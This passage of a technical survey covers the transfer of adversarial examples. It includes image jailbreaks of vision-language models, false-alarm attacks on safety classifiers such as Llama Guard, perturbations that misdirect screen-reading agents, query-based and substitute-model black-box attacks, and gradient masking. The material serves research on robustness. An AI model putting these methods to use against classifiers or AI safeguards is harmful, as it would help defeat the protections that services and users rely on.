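Gupta and colleagues conclude that text is the data for a vision-language model, while an image acts more like a perturbation of the activations. The language model receives the image as a list of vectors that, like those in a soft prompt, need not match any words.

Several results suggest that the projector prevents image attacks from transferring. On 100 ordinary pictures, no two of the models that could be compared had similar vectors just after the projector, although models with the same language model had very similar activations again in the final layer. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack transferred. Soft prompts enter at the same place and failed to transfer between unrelated language models, so the successful targets probably had related ones.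 When Schaeffer and colleagues tested different training procedures, training the projector alone first was enough to prevent transfer.

However, the derivation doesn't apply to images, because both models receive the same pixels. If the models computed the same function, a perturbed image would transfer perfectly, just as a suffix would, however differently they represented it internally. Since the images fail to transfer, the two models must respond differently to them, even if they describe ordinary photographs similarly. Calling an image an internal perturbation is a reasonable guess about where that difference arises, but it doesn't prove that images can't transfer.

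The projector can't explain every failure either. Rando and colleagues (2024) found poor transfer of image jailbreaks between versions of Chameleon, a model that processes image and text tokens together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent images differently internally, but they didn't test this.

### Safety classifiers

Many services use a separate model to check pictures and requests before the main model receives them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked four such safety classifiers to produce false alarms. In their scenario, an attacker posts slightly altered but harmless pictures online, and a service then blocks the requests of people who use those pictures.

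The attacker can't know what request a user will add, so the attack needs to work with any request. Shi, Yin and colleagues therefore pushed each picture's encoding towards the encodings of a varied set of violent, sexual or otherwise prohibited pictures, while also training the perturbation to produce the output "unsafe". With a budget of 16/255, the classifiers wrongly flagged 75.6% to 85.9% of cases when the perturbation was computed on the same classifier, but only 0.7% to 3.7% when it was computed on one of the other three. Perturbations computed on Llama Guard, for example, caused false alarms in 0.9% of cases on LLaVA Guard and 3.7% on Qwen Guard.

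Shi, Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' different vision encoders. This is plausible because the attack works on one encoder's features, but they didn't compare classifiers that share an encoder. The attack also wasn't designed to transfer, and targeted attacks without that design often fail between ordinary image classifiers too. The low rates on safety classifiers may therefore be due more to the type of attack than to the use of language models.

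These perturbations were fairly robust to changes in the image. With a budget of 8/255, the success rate on Llama Guard fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression and to 67.0% after blurring. By contrast, Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations almost always stopped working after minor changes to the image. An attack can therefore survive considerable changes to the image and still fail on another model.

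Weak transfer helps the attacker in this scenario. A company that wants to disrupt a competitor's service would prefer that the attack not affect its own safety classifier. If the competitor uses one of these classifiers unchanged, the company also doesn't need transfer, because the weights are public and it can compute the attack on them directly.

### Agents that read screens

Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at a screenshot and deciding where to click. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround, with perturbations of up to 16/255. An untargeted attack succeeded if the click missed the correct button or field, and a targeted attack succeeded if it landed on another one the attacker had chosen. They counted only tasks the model performed correctly on the original screenshot.

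The models write coordinates digit by digit on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so an error in the hundreds place moves the click 100 times as far as the same error in the last place. Ran and Zhao compared MissClick, which takes this into account, with two simpler attacks. One makes the screenshot's encoding as different as possible from the original, and the other treats the coordinates as ordinary text.

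| Attack | Goal | Source | Success on the source | Success on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MissClick | Untargeted | OS-Atlas | 75.07% | 17.01% |
| MissClick | Untargeted | UGround | 72.93% | 38.56% |
| Change the encoding | Untargeted | OS-Atlas | 58.45% | 14.16% |
| Change the encoding | Untargeted | UGround | 42.21% | 54.72% |
| MissClick | Targeted | OS-Atlas | 44.86% | 3.37% |
| MissClick | Targeted | UGround | 62.67% | 8.71% |
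| Coordinates as text | Targeted | OS-Atlas | 13.13% | 1.75% |
| Coordinates as text | Targeted | UGround | 15.61% | 4.16% |

The targeted attacks transferred poorly in both directions, but one untargeted attack transferred well. Ran and Zhao altered screenshots to change how UGround encoded them, and these screenshots misled OS-Atlas more often than UGround. OS-Atlas is easier to disrupt this way, since the same attack computed directly on it succeeded 58.45% of the time. The transferred attack's success rate was less than 4 percentage points lower, so knowing the weights of OS-Atlas would have helped the attacker little.

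MissClick was far more effective on UGround than the simpler attack, which only damages the image encoding. When both attacks were transferred from UGround to OS-Atlas, MissClick was less effective, at 38.56% compared with 54.72%. Iterative attacks on image classifiers show a similar reversal. MissClick optimises UGround's exact output, so it may rely more on how UGround turns an encoding into coordinates, while damage to the encoding should affect any model that processes images in a similar way. However, MissClick transferred slightly better than the simpler attack from OS-Atlas to UGround, and two models are too few to settle the matter.

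The MissClick perturbations were also easier to disrupt than those used on the safety classifiers. JPEG compression or blurring cut untargeted success on the source models to between 13% and 21%, and targeted success to less than 5%. The same processing lowered the models' accuracy on unattacked screenshots by up to 5 percentage points.

### Images that change what a model reports

An attacker may want a model to misread a picture rather than break its rules. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-box Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on open models and used them to make commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, describe pictures in ways the attacker had chosen. Vision-language models are therefore not generally immune to transferred images.

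Earlier studies had suggested the same. Schaeffer and colleagues compiled a table of previous image attacks on vision-language models, in which the results for jailbreaks are mixed. The table lists transfer as successful in both studies that tried to make models misclassify pictures, one of which attacked Google's chatbot Bard.

Gupta and colleagues note three ways in which successful attacks differed from Schaeffer and colleagues'. Some made meaningful changes to the picture instead of adding noise, some only provoked toxic language, and some aimed at one output instead of at every harmful request. They say it is unclear which difference matters most.

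The attack's goal may explain much of the difference. Vision encoders trained on similar pictures probably share many features, including non-robust ones. If a perturbation makes the encoding of a dog picture resemble that of a cat picture in several encoders, each model's projector already maps that encoding to something the language model treats as a cat. An image that defeats refusals has no such existing mapping to exploit, because no ordinary picture means "answer every request".

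Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, and the false alarms on safety classifiers are a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The attack that caused them also changed what a picture seemed to show, by making harmless scenes resemble violent or sexual ones, but it hardly transferred. An attacker can target features that encoders share, but a perturbation computed on a single encoder can still depend mostly on features that only that encoder uses.

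## Methods that make perturbations transfer better

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the source network. Zhang and colleagues use the same analogy, comparing optimising a perturbation to training and trying it on other networks to testing. The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, which is any measure that makes it harder to fit accidental details.

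One piece of evidence for this view comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*. They ran three momentum-based attacks for up to 100 steps and found that transfer peaked within about 10. More steps didn't help and sometimes did harm, much as a model can get worse on new data if training goes on too long. (Targeted attacks are harder to optimise, and researchers commonly give them 300 steps.)

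Most of the remedies keep the iterative update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )

and change only how the attacker computes gₜ. In the plain attack, gₜ is the source network's gradient at the current image, ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y).

### Several source networks at once

The most direct remedy is to fit the perturbation to more networks. Liu and colleagues introduced this method in 2016. For a targeted attack on k networks, they minimised

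−log( a₁J₁(x′) + … + aₖJₖ(x′) )

where Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i gives to the attacker's chosen label, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. They attacked four of their five ImageNet networks at a time, with equal weights, and tested the images on the fifth. The table compares the results with those for single source networks.

| Held-out network | Chosen label, one source | Chosen label, four sources | Accuracy left after untargeted attack, one source | Accuracy left after untargeted attack, four sources |
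|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 19–39% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 13–38% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 17–34% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 19–21% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5–18% | 5% |

Targeted success rose from at most 4% to between 11% and 46%. The targeted perturbations were also larger, with a root-mean-square size of about 30 instead of 23, but single-source perturbations of that size had almost never produced the chosen label. The untargeted perturbations transferred better even though they were smaller than before, at about 17.

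The figures for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are probably a better guide than the ResNet figures to how well an attack will transfer to an unfamiliar target. When Liu and colleagues held out one ResNet, they still used the other two as sources.

The same images also transferred better to Clarifai, the commercial service, where the share of targeted examples that received a label close to the chosen one rose from 2% to 18%.

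Averaging helps because the parts of the gradients that the sources share add up, while the rest partly cancels. Suppose all the gradients have the same length and any two have a cosine of c. The average of k source gradients then has a cosine with a held-out network's gradient of

c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If c is 0.02, as it was between VGG-16 and the other networks, four sources raise the cosine only to 0.039, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.14. This is consistent with another of Liu and colleagues' results, that single-step targeted attacks transferred no better from four networks than from one. The large gains came from the 100-step attack, which can keep adjusting the image until it fools several networks.

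Each of the four source networks gave the chosen label to between 63% and 99% of the images. Some images did not fool all four because the objective rewards a high average probability and doesn't require success on each network. Waseda and colleagues saw a similar drop in success on the source networks when they added a second one.

The choice of source models limits how well perturbations transfer. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, replacing ResNet-50 with four convolutional sources raised untargeted success on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%, but on ViT only from 14.5% to 32.2%. For image jailbreaks, Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer to models outside the source group, even with eight source models.

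### Random changes to the input

An attacker with only one network can imitate a group of them by changing the image at random before each gradient calculation. The new gradient is an average over N altered copies:

gₜ = (1/N) × [ ∇ₓL(θ, T₁(xₜ), y) + … + ∇ₓL(θ, T_N(xₜ), y) ]

Each Tₖ is a random alteration of the image, such as resizing it and padding its edges. Liu, Ye and colleagues call this an implicit ensemble because altering the input and then applying the network amounts to applying a slightly different network.

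A perturbation that depends on the exact position of a few pixels will work on some shifted or stretched copies of the image and fail on others, so it contributes little to the average. One that changes the look of an animal's fur should still work after a small shift or stretch. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that small shifts and stretches disabled most perturbations designed to fool only one network.

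Zhao and colleagues found that moving or resizing the picture worked better than changing its brightness, adding noise or mixing in other pictures. With ResNet-50 as the source, random resizing and padding raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on VGG-19 from 72.7% to 99.1%, and on Inception v3 from 43.6% to 69.8%.

More copies generally help, but each needs its own gradient calculation. Liu, Ye and colleagues tried 10 to 101 copies per step and found that some attacks kept improving while others gained little.

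### Momentum

Momentum averages over time instead of over copies. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients:

gₜ = μ gₜ₋₁ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

Dividing each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries stops one large gradient from dominating. The number μ sets how much of the old total to keep. With μ = 1, a component that appears in all of the first ten gradients grows tenfold, while one whose sign varies at random typically grows about √10 (3.2) times.

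Momentum favours directions that stay useful as the attack changes the image. These directions are more likely to reflect the broad shape of the loss than its small irregularities, and different networks have more of the broad shape in common. This argument is less direct than the one for using several source networks, because every gradient still comes from the same network.

### Flat regions of the loss

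Other attacks look for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. If the target's loss surface is a slightly distorted version of the source's, a narrow peak on the source may be missing at the same point on the target, but a broad plateau should still be there. Such an attack should avoid errors like the small hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's decision region.

One version solves

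maximise over x′ the minimum over n of L(θ, x′ + n, y)

where n is a small extra change. At each step, the attacker first looks for the n that lowers the loss most, and then computes gₜ at xₜ + n instead of at xₜ. Another version subtracts a penalty for a long gradient from the loss, since a long gradient means that the surface is steep.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a region can lie next to a sharp drop in loss even when the loss barely changes within a very small neighbourhood or the gradients are small. They call this "deceptive flatness" and combine the two measures to avoid it.

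Attacks of this kind transfer well, but that doesn't prove flatness is the reason. Many of them also average gradients from several nearby points, which may improve transfer on its own.

### Objectives inside the network

The attacker can also replace the loss itself. Instead of aiming at the network's output, a feature attack changes the activations in a middle layer, for instance by maximising

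‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the list of activations in that layer. The idea is that middle layers detect parts and textures that many networks use, while the final layers combine them in ways more specific to one network. The attacker still changes only the pixels, so the target doesn't need to store these features in the same internal coordinates.

Zhao and colleagues tested layers at four depths in ResNet-50. A middle layer always gave the best transfer, and the last layer did much worse than the earlier ones.

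An attack that treats all activations alike wastes part of its perturbation budget on features that hardly affect the decision. The attack FIA therefore weights each activation, using gradients averaged over randomly masked copies of the image. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FIA fooled Inception v3 on 88.4% of images, compared with 43.6% for the plain attack. One attack that used only an unweighted feature objective did no better than the plain attack on Inception v3 and did worse on two other networks.

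### How much each change helps

The table shows untargeted success rates from Wang and colleagues' benchmark at 16/255. ResNet-50 is the source, except in the row with four sources. OPS combines random changes to the input with random noise around the current image.

| Change to the attack | Method | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain iterative | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
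| Random resizing and padding | DIM | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Four convolutional sources | Basic ensemble | (a source) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| Middle-layer objective | FIA | 71.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| Middle-layer objective | BFA | 94.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| Flat region | PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% | 73.6% |
| Flat region | MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuned source | DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| Random input changes and noise | OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

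Many of these methods include momentum, and they need very different amounts of computation, so the table can't show which idea is best on its own. In the table, though, an attack computed on a single well-regularised source can transfer better than a basic attack computed on four networks.

FIA helps on VGG-16 but not on ViT, where it does slightly worse than momentum alone. Its weights may pick out features that matter mainly to convolutional networks. BFA is meant to suppress features specific to the source network, and it does much better on both transformers.

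### Slightly robust source networks

The attacker can also choose a source network with fewer weaknesses that other networks don't share. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different L2 budgets, including 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

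The attack perturbed 1,000 ImageNet pictures towards randomly chosen labels, using 300 steps, momentum, random input changes and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks gave the chosen label. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions rather than with ImageNet labels.

| Source's training budget | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
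| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The attack was the same in all three rows, so the difference comes from the source network. Success against the convolutional networks kept falling beyond a budget of 1.

Ordinary networks rely partly on non-robust features, which small perturbations can change, and not always on the same ones. Adversarially training the source network with a tiny budget makes the most fragile features unreliable, so the network depends more on sturdier ones that other networks have probably learned too. Springer and colleagues suggest that with too large a budget, the source network stops using many non-robust features that ordinary networks still use. The attack then does not change those features, although changing them would have fooled the target.

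To test this account, they made perturbations that targeted the source network's internal features instead of a label. Perturbations computed on slightly robust networks had a similar effect on the features of every target they tested, while those computed on ordinary networks did so to a much lesser extent. This result supports the idea that a slightly robust network shares features with many others, even when those others share few with each other.

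The best amount of robustness depends on the target network and the loss. The figures above are for a loss that directly raises the network's score for the chosen label. With the more common cross-entropy loss, a source budget of 1 did better on VGG-16 than a budget of 0.1, at 69.3% compared with 59.4%.

### Uneven comparisons and more visible perturbations

Reported improvements are often hard to trust because researchers give competing attacks different resources. Zhao and colleagues compared five attacks that change the input, giving each the same number of copies of the input. The oldest, random resizing and padding, did best in every case, even though the newer methods were supposed to be improvements. With ResNet-50 as the source and five copies, it led the next best by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

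Wang and colleagues found the same problem in 2026 when they tested more than 100 attacks under common settings. Several gradient-based attacks transferred less well than an older method that their inventors could have used as a baseline.

Liu, Ye and colleagues gave every attack in their comparison 21 copies per step. However, they chose their own attack's settings by its average success on six convolutional networks and five transformers, apparently the same ones they used for the comparison. They ran most of the rival attacks without modification. A real attacker could not tune an attack on the target, so their attack's measured lead may be somewhat too large.

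Attacks with the same limit of 16/255 can also differ in how many pixel values they change by the full amount. Zhao and colleagues used five image-quality measures to assess how visible the perturbations were, and nearly all the transfer attacks scored worse than the plain attack. The sizes in the table are approximate conversions from one of these measures, on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Root-mean-square change |
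|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 43.6% | 10.0 |
| Momentum | 55.8% | 14.6 |
| Random resizing and padding | 69.8% | 10.2 |
| FIA (middle-layer objective) | 88.4% | 12.0 |
| CDA (trained generator) | 97.8% | 15.7 |

Momentum made the perturbation almost 50% larger by this measure, and larger perturbations transfer better anyway, so part of its benefit may come from size. Random resizing transferred far better than momentum, even though its perturbations were barely larger than the plain attack's, so size can't explain much of its benefit.

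CDA produces the perturbation with a neural network trained in advance. It adds a similar pattern to different pictures, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests it made the target model label almost all of them "harp". This is a successful untargeted attack, but anyone who looked at the labels would soon notice the problem.

### How much of the gap remains

Untargeted attacks at 16/255 now work almost as well when transferred between ordinary convolutional networks as they do on the network they were computed on. With OPS, the gap is about 1 percentage point in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and 3 to 9 points when the targets are transformers. It is wider when the attacker uses fewer altered copies per step.

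Targeted attacks still lose much more of their success when transferred to other networks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, L2T is the best attack against most undefended models. It succeeds every time on ResNet-50, 79% to 89% of the time on other convolutional networks, and 41.5% to 93.6% of the time on transformers. These figures don't apply to small perturbations or to more demanding goals, such as changing how a whole spoken sentence is transcribed, although similar methods have made commercial vision-language models misdescribe pictures.

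Most of these methods rarely work against adversarially trained models. On one such model, L2T produced the chosen label for only 0.2% of images, and seven of the other eight targeted attacks did no better. The eighth, OPS, succeeded on 45.2%, but this is more than twice its rate on undefended VGG-16, so the figure needs checking.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found that an attack designed for transfer mostly failed even without a limit on pixel changes. They ran the attack, a variant of the method that won a 2021 competition, on a group of source networks, and only 108 of 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The changes in the successful images were also noticeable. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), people rated these images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for real photographs.

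Several things made this test hard for the attacker. Fazlija and colleagues chose clear pictures that the target classified correctly with high confidence. The attack also stops at the smallest change that fools a separate set of networks, so it may not have used its full strength. The target also resisted some white-box attacks. One succeeded on only 8.1% of the images, though another, which recolours pictures conspicuously, reached 92.2%. The 3.6% therefore reflects the target's own robustness as well as poor transfer.

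An attacker who suspects that the target is adversarially trained can use a more robust source. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, perturbations from such a source raised one robust network's error rate to 62.0%, while no other attack got it above 26.0%. The network was already wrong on 22.2% of the unmodified images, so the other attacks added at most 3.8 percentage points. But against VGG-19, the same robust source did slightly worse than the plain attack (68.7% compared with 72.7%), so the attacker has to guess correctly how the target was trained.

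## Black-box attacks that need no transfer, and misleading robustness tests

An attacker who can send inputs to the target and read its outputs doesn't have to guess how its developers trained it. In *N ATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) used such queries to attack 13 defended image classifiers. When they tried adversarial examples from some of these networks on others, most failed. But the same query attack, run separately on each target, defeated most of the defences. Weak transfer therefore protects a network mainly against attackers who get no feedback from it.

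### Estimating the gradient from scores

Many services return a score for each label, and an attacker can use these scores to estimate the gradient. The obvious way is to change one pixel value slightly and see how much the loss changes. This gives only one entry of the gradient, so a single step of the attack on a 224 by 224 colour picture takes over 150,000 queries.

A cheaper method changes all the pixels at once. The attacker adds b different patterns of random noise u₁ to u_b to the picture, each scaled by a small number σ, and computes

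estimated gradient = (1/bσ) × [ L(x + σu₁) u₁ + … + L(x + σu_b) u_b ]

Patterns that raise the loss count more in the average, so it leans towards the true gradient. The attacker then uses this average in projected gradient descent as if it had been computed from the network's weights.

The estimate is unreliable when a network's scores change erratically, as they do with some defences. N ATTACK therefore searches for a distribution of perturbations that works well on average, since averaging smooths out the erratic changes. Its standard settings allow up to 600 steps of 300 queries, or 180,000 queries per image. With a good starting point, it often succeeded in fewer than 100 steps.

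### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. It first adds thin vertical stripes to the picture, randomly raising or lowering each colour by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a random square, changes the perturbation inside it, and queries the target. It keeps the change if the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label has shrunk, and otherwise undoes it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

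Squares work well because convolutional filters process small square patches, and a uniform square fills many of these patches completely. An attack that changed scattered pixels independently needed an average of 401 queries to fool ResNet-50, compared with 73 for squares.

The table shows untargeted results on ImageNet with a budget of nearly 13/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts include only successful attacks.

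| Target | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the plain iterative attack transferred from ResNet-50 did far worse on VGG-16, even with a larger budget, although the best transfer attack came close.

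With a smaller perturbation budget, the search takes more queries but can still succeed. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, ran Square Attack on Inception v3 with up to 84,000 queries per image. The median was 32 queries at 12/255 and 263 at 6/255, where the success rate was 99.0%. Their own attack, which makes new perturbations from the most successful ones, reached 99.5% at 6/255 with a median of 276 queries.

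### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the target returns only its top label, small changes to the image usually don't change that label, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got around this by starting from an image that the target already misclassifies and moving it towards the original. The starting image is random noise for an untargeted attack and a real image of the chosen class for a targeted one.

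Each round of the Boundary Attack begins with a small random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the target still mislabels the image, the attack tries a small step towards the original and keeps it if the label is still wrong. The random steps can move the image along the decision boundary to places where the boundary is closer to the original. The attack adjusts their size so that about half of them leave the image mislabelled, as expected if the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step.

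On ResNet-50, the final perturbations were smaller than those from the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack and slightly larger than those from DeepFool, another white-box attack. Finding them took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool computed only 37 gradients. But these perturbations were far smaller than most attackers need. Assuming pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1, their typical root-mean-square size was less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce an image that any person would call a cat but the network still labelled a Dalmatian.

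Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. The perturbations were mostly much larger than on the ImageNet networks, at roughly 8 to 25 steps, though many were still hard to see. They tried only a few pictures and gave no success rate, so their results show that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how often.

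Later label-only attacks use fewer queries. Many compare search directions by measuring the distance to the boundary in each, which takes several queries per direction. *ADBA* (2024) instead tests two directions at the same distance. If only one fools the target, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly.

### Training a copy of the target

An attacker can also spend the queries on building a better source network. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with a small set of images, asked the target to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then made a new image from each old one:

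new x = x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's output for the target's label)

Here λ is 0.1, and the step goes in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the set, so starting with 100 images, six rounds require 6,400 labels. When the researchers sent random noise as queries instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

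Their first target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, trained automatically on images they had uploaded. They never saw its design or weights. The table shows how often the classifier mislabeled one-step examples computed on two substitutes, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Starting images | Substitute's accuracy | Target's error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from a standard test set | 81.2% | 84.24% |
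| 100 drawn by the researchers | 67.0% | 78.72% |

The substitute didn't have to read digits very accurately, because it only needed a decision boundary similar to the target's. In a separate test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy.

Adversarial examples computed on logistic regression substitutes, trained with only 800 labels, caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Both models misclassified about 8% of unmodified digits. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which made it easy to copy. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that neural networks and logistic regressions could serve as substitutes for every other kind of classifier they studied except decision trees.

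These are easy targets by current standards. A budget of 0.3 lets an attack change every pixel by almost a third of its range, which people can tolerate in a picture of a digit but not in a photograph. Brendel and colleagues objected that nobody had yet shown that this method of training substitute models works on images as varied as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Substitute training still relies on transfer, but the attacker trains the source network to resemble the target. If the copy were exact, a transferred attack would be a white-box attack, which is why *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* warns about attackers who steal a close enough copy.

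How closely a substitute must match the target network depends on the weakness being attacked. Nakkiran's perturbations rarely fooled even a new network with the same design and training data as the one they were computed on, so an attacker probably couldn't find such perturbations using a copy that only matches the target's labels on ordinary pictures. For weaknesses that many networks share, the inaccurate substitutes in Papernot and colleagues' tests were good enough.

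### Limits on query attacks

A service can block Square Attack and ordinary gradient estimation by hiding its scores, but this doesn't stop the Boundary Attack or substitute training. An attacker who sees only labels may need thousands of queries per image, compared with a few dozen for one who sees scores. Some targets can't be queried at all. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier inside a self-driving car, although an attacker may get around this by buying the same car.

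The number of queries needed also depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to change. Square Attack starts again for each image, so at 73 queries each, 10,000 images would take 730,000 queries. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitutes for Amazon and Google on 800 labels, then perturbed 10,000 digits without querying the target again. Substitute training therefore suits an attacker with many inputs, while an attacker who needs a particular input to work is better off querying the target directly.

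A defender can also look for suspicious queries. Square Attack and the Boundary Attack send long runs of nearly identical images, which few ordinary customers would do. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that a very large number of queries would be easy to notice, but they argue that attackers could spread them over many colluding users. This would evade a limit on each account, but it might not evade a service that compares incoming images across all accounts. They did not test either kind of detector. Even a good detector would have to catch a substitute attack while the attacker is still collecting labels, because the final adversarial example may be the only altered version of that image the service receives.

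### Chen and Liu's theory of transfer

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, use a simplified model to try to explain why transfer attacks usually succeeded less often than other black-box attacks in earlier experiments.

The model assumes that natural inputs lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The classes are at least 2λ apart, the attacker's budget is at most λ, and the target makes no mistakes on natural inputs. Both source and target have the form

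f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x)

For two classes, f_b is positive if x is closer to the first class as the network has learned it and negative if x is closer to the second. The factor φ depends only on the distance from x to the learned surface. It is 1 on the surface, 0 at a distance r, and negative beyond that. An attacker who moves the input more than r off the surface therefore reverses the sign of f, which changes the label.

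Chen and Liu prove that if the source and target have the same φ, every adversarial example computed on the source transfers, as long as the original input lies in a region that the source has learned to classify. This holds even if the source has learned the wrong label for that region, which may explain why Papernot and colleagues' inaccurate substitutes worked.

They also prove that every natural input has an adversarial example if r is smaller than both the budget and a constant that depends on how sharply the surface curves. Suppose r is 2 and the budget is 3. Next to a flat surface, the attacker can move the input 2.5 units away and change the label. But if the surface folds back on itself so that other parts lie 3 units away on both sides, no point in between is more than 1.5 units from the surface, so the attack fails.

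Chen and Liu take this as a reason why transfer rates are hard to improve, but in the folded case the target has no adversarial example near that input, so a query attack would fail too. The result explains why some inputs are hard to attack, but not why transfer does worse than queries, and Chen and Liu don't prove a direct comparison between the two. The theory also makes a strong assumption about the form of f. They checked a weaker version of that assumption on a small network that separated two clusters of points in three dimensions, which is weak evidence that the theory applies to photographs.

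### Gradient masking

Query attacks also exposed a problem with how researchers tested defences. Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples, so a white-box attack fails and the network looks robust.

The three-pixel network A from the start shows how little this takes. Multiplying all its weights by 100 changes the score of the original input from 0.5 to 50 and that of the perturbed input from −0.1 to −10. Every score keeps its sign, so the network gives every input the same label as before. But the probability of "cat" for the original input is now so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 minus this probability, so it is computed as zero and the one-step attack does nothing. An attacker who computes the perturbed input on the old version of A and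 sends it to the new one still gets "dog".

Defensive distillation, an early defence, failed in much the same way. It divides a network's scores by a number T during training but not when the network is in use. As Brendel and colleagues explain, this makes the scores T times larger and pushes the probabilities to 0 or 1. The success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but it recovered almost completely when attackers used the raw scores instead of the probabilities. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found perturbations of about the same size for distilled and ordinary networks on handwritten digits. Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack also worked on distilled networks, because the substitute was not distilled.

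Andriushchenko and colleagues found a more surprising case in a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations. With an L2 budget of 2.5, its accuracy was 69.2% after one run of projected gradient descent, 36.0% after 100 runs from different random starting points, and 2.4% after Square Attack, which does not use the network's weights. Anyone who ran only the standard white-box test would have badly overestimated the network's resistance to L2 attacks.

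In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference that year. All nine were reported to resist white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on a kind of gradient masking termed obfuscated gradients, and the researchers developed attacks to get around it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* points out that masking can arise by accident.

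### Training that weakens the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found an accidental case in networks adversarially trained on one-step examples. The table gives ImageNet error rates under a one-step attack that aims for the least likely label, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. In the last column, the attacker takes a random step using half the budget, then follows the target's own gradient.

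| Target | No attack | Computed on the target | Transferred from Inception v4 | Random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

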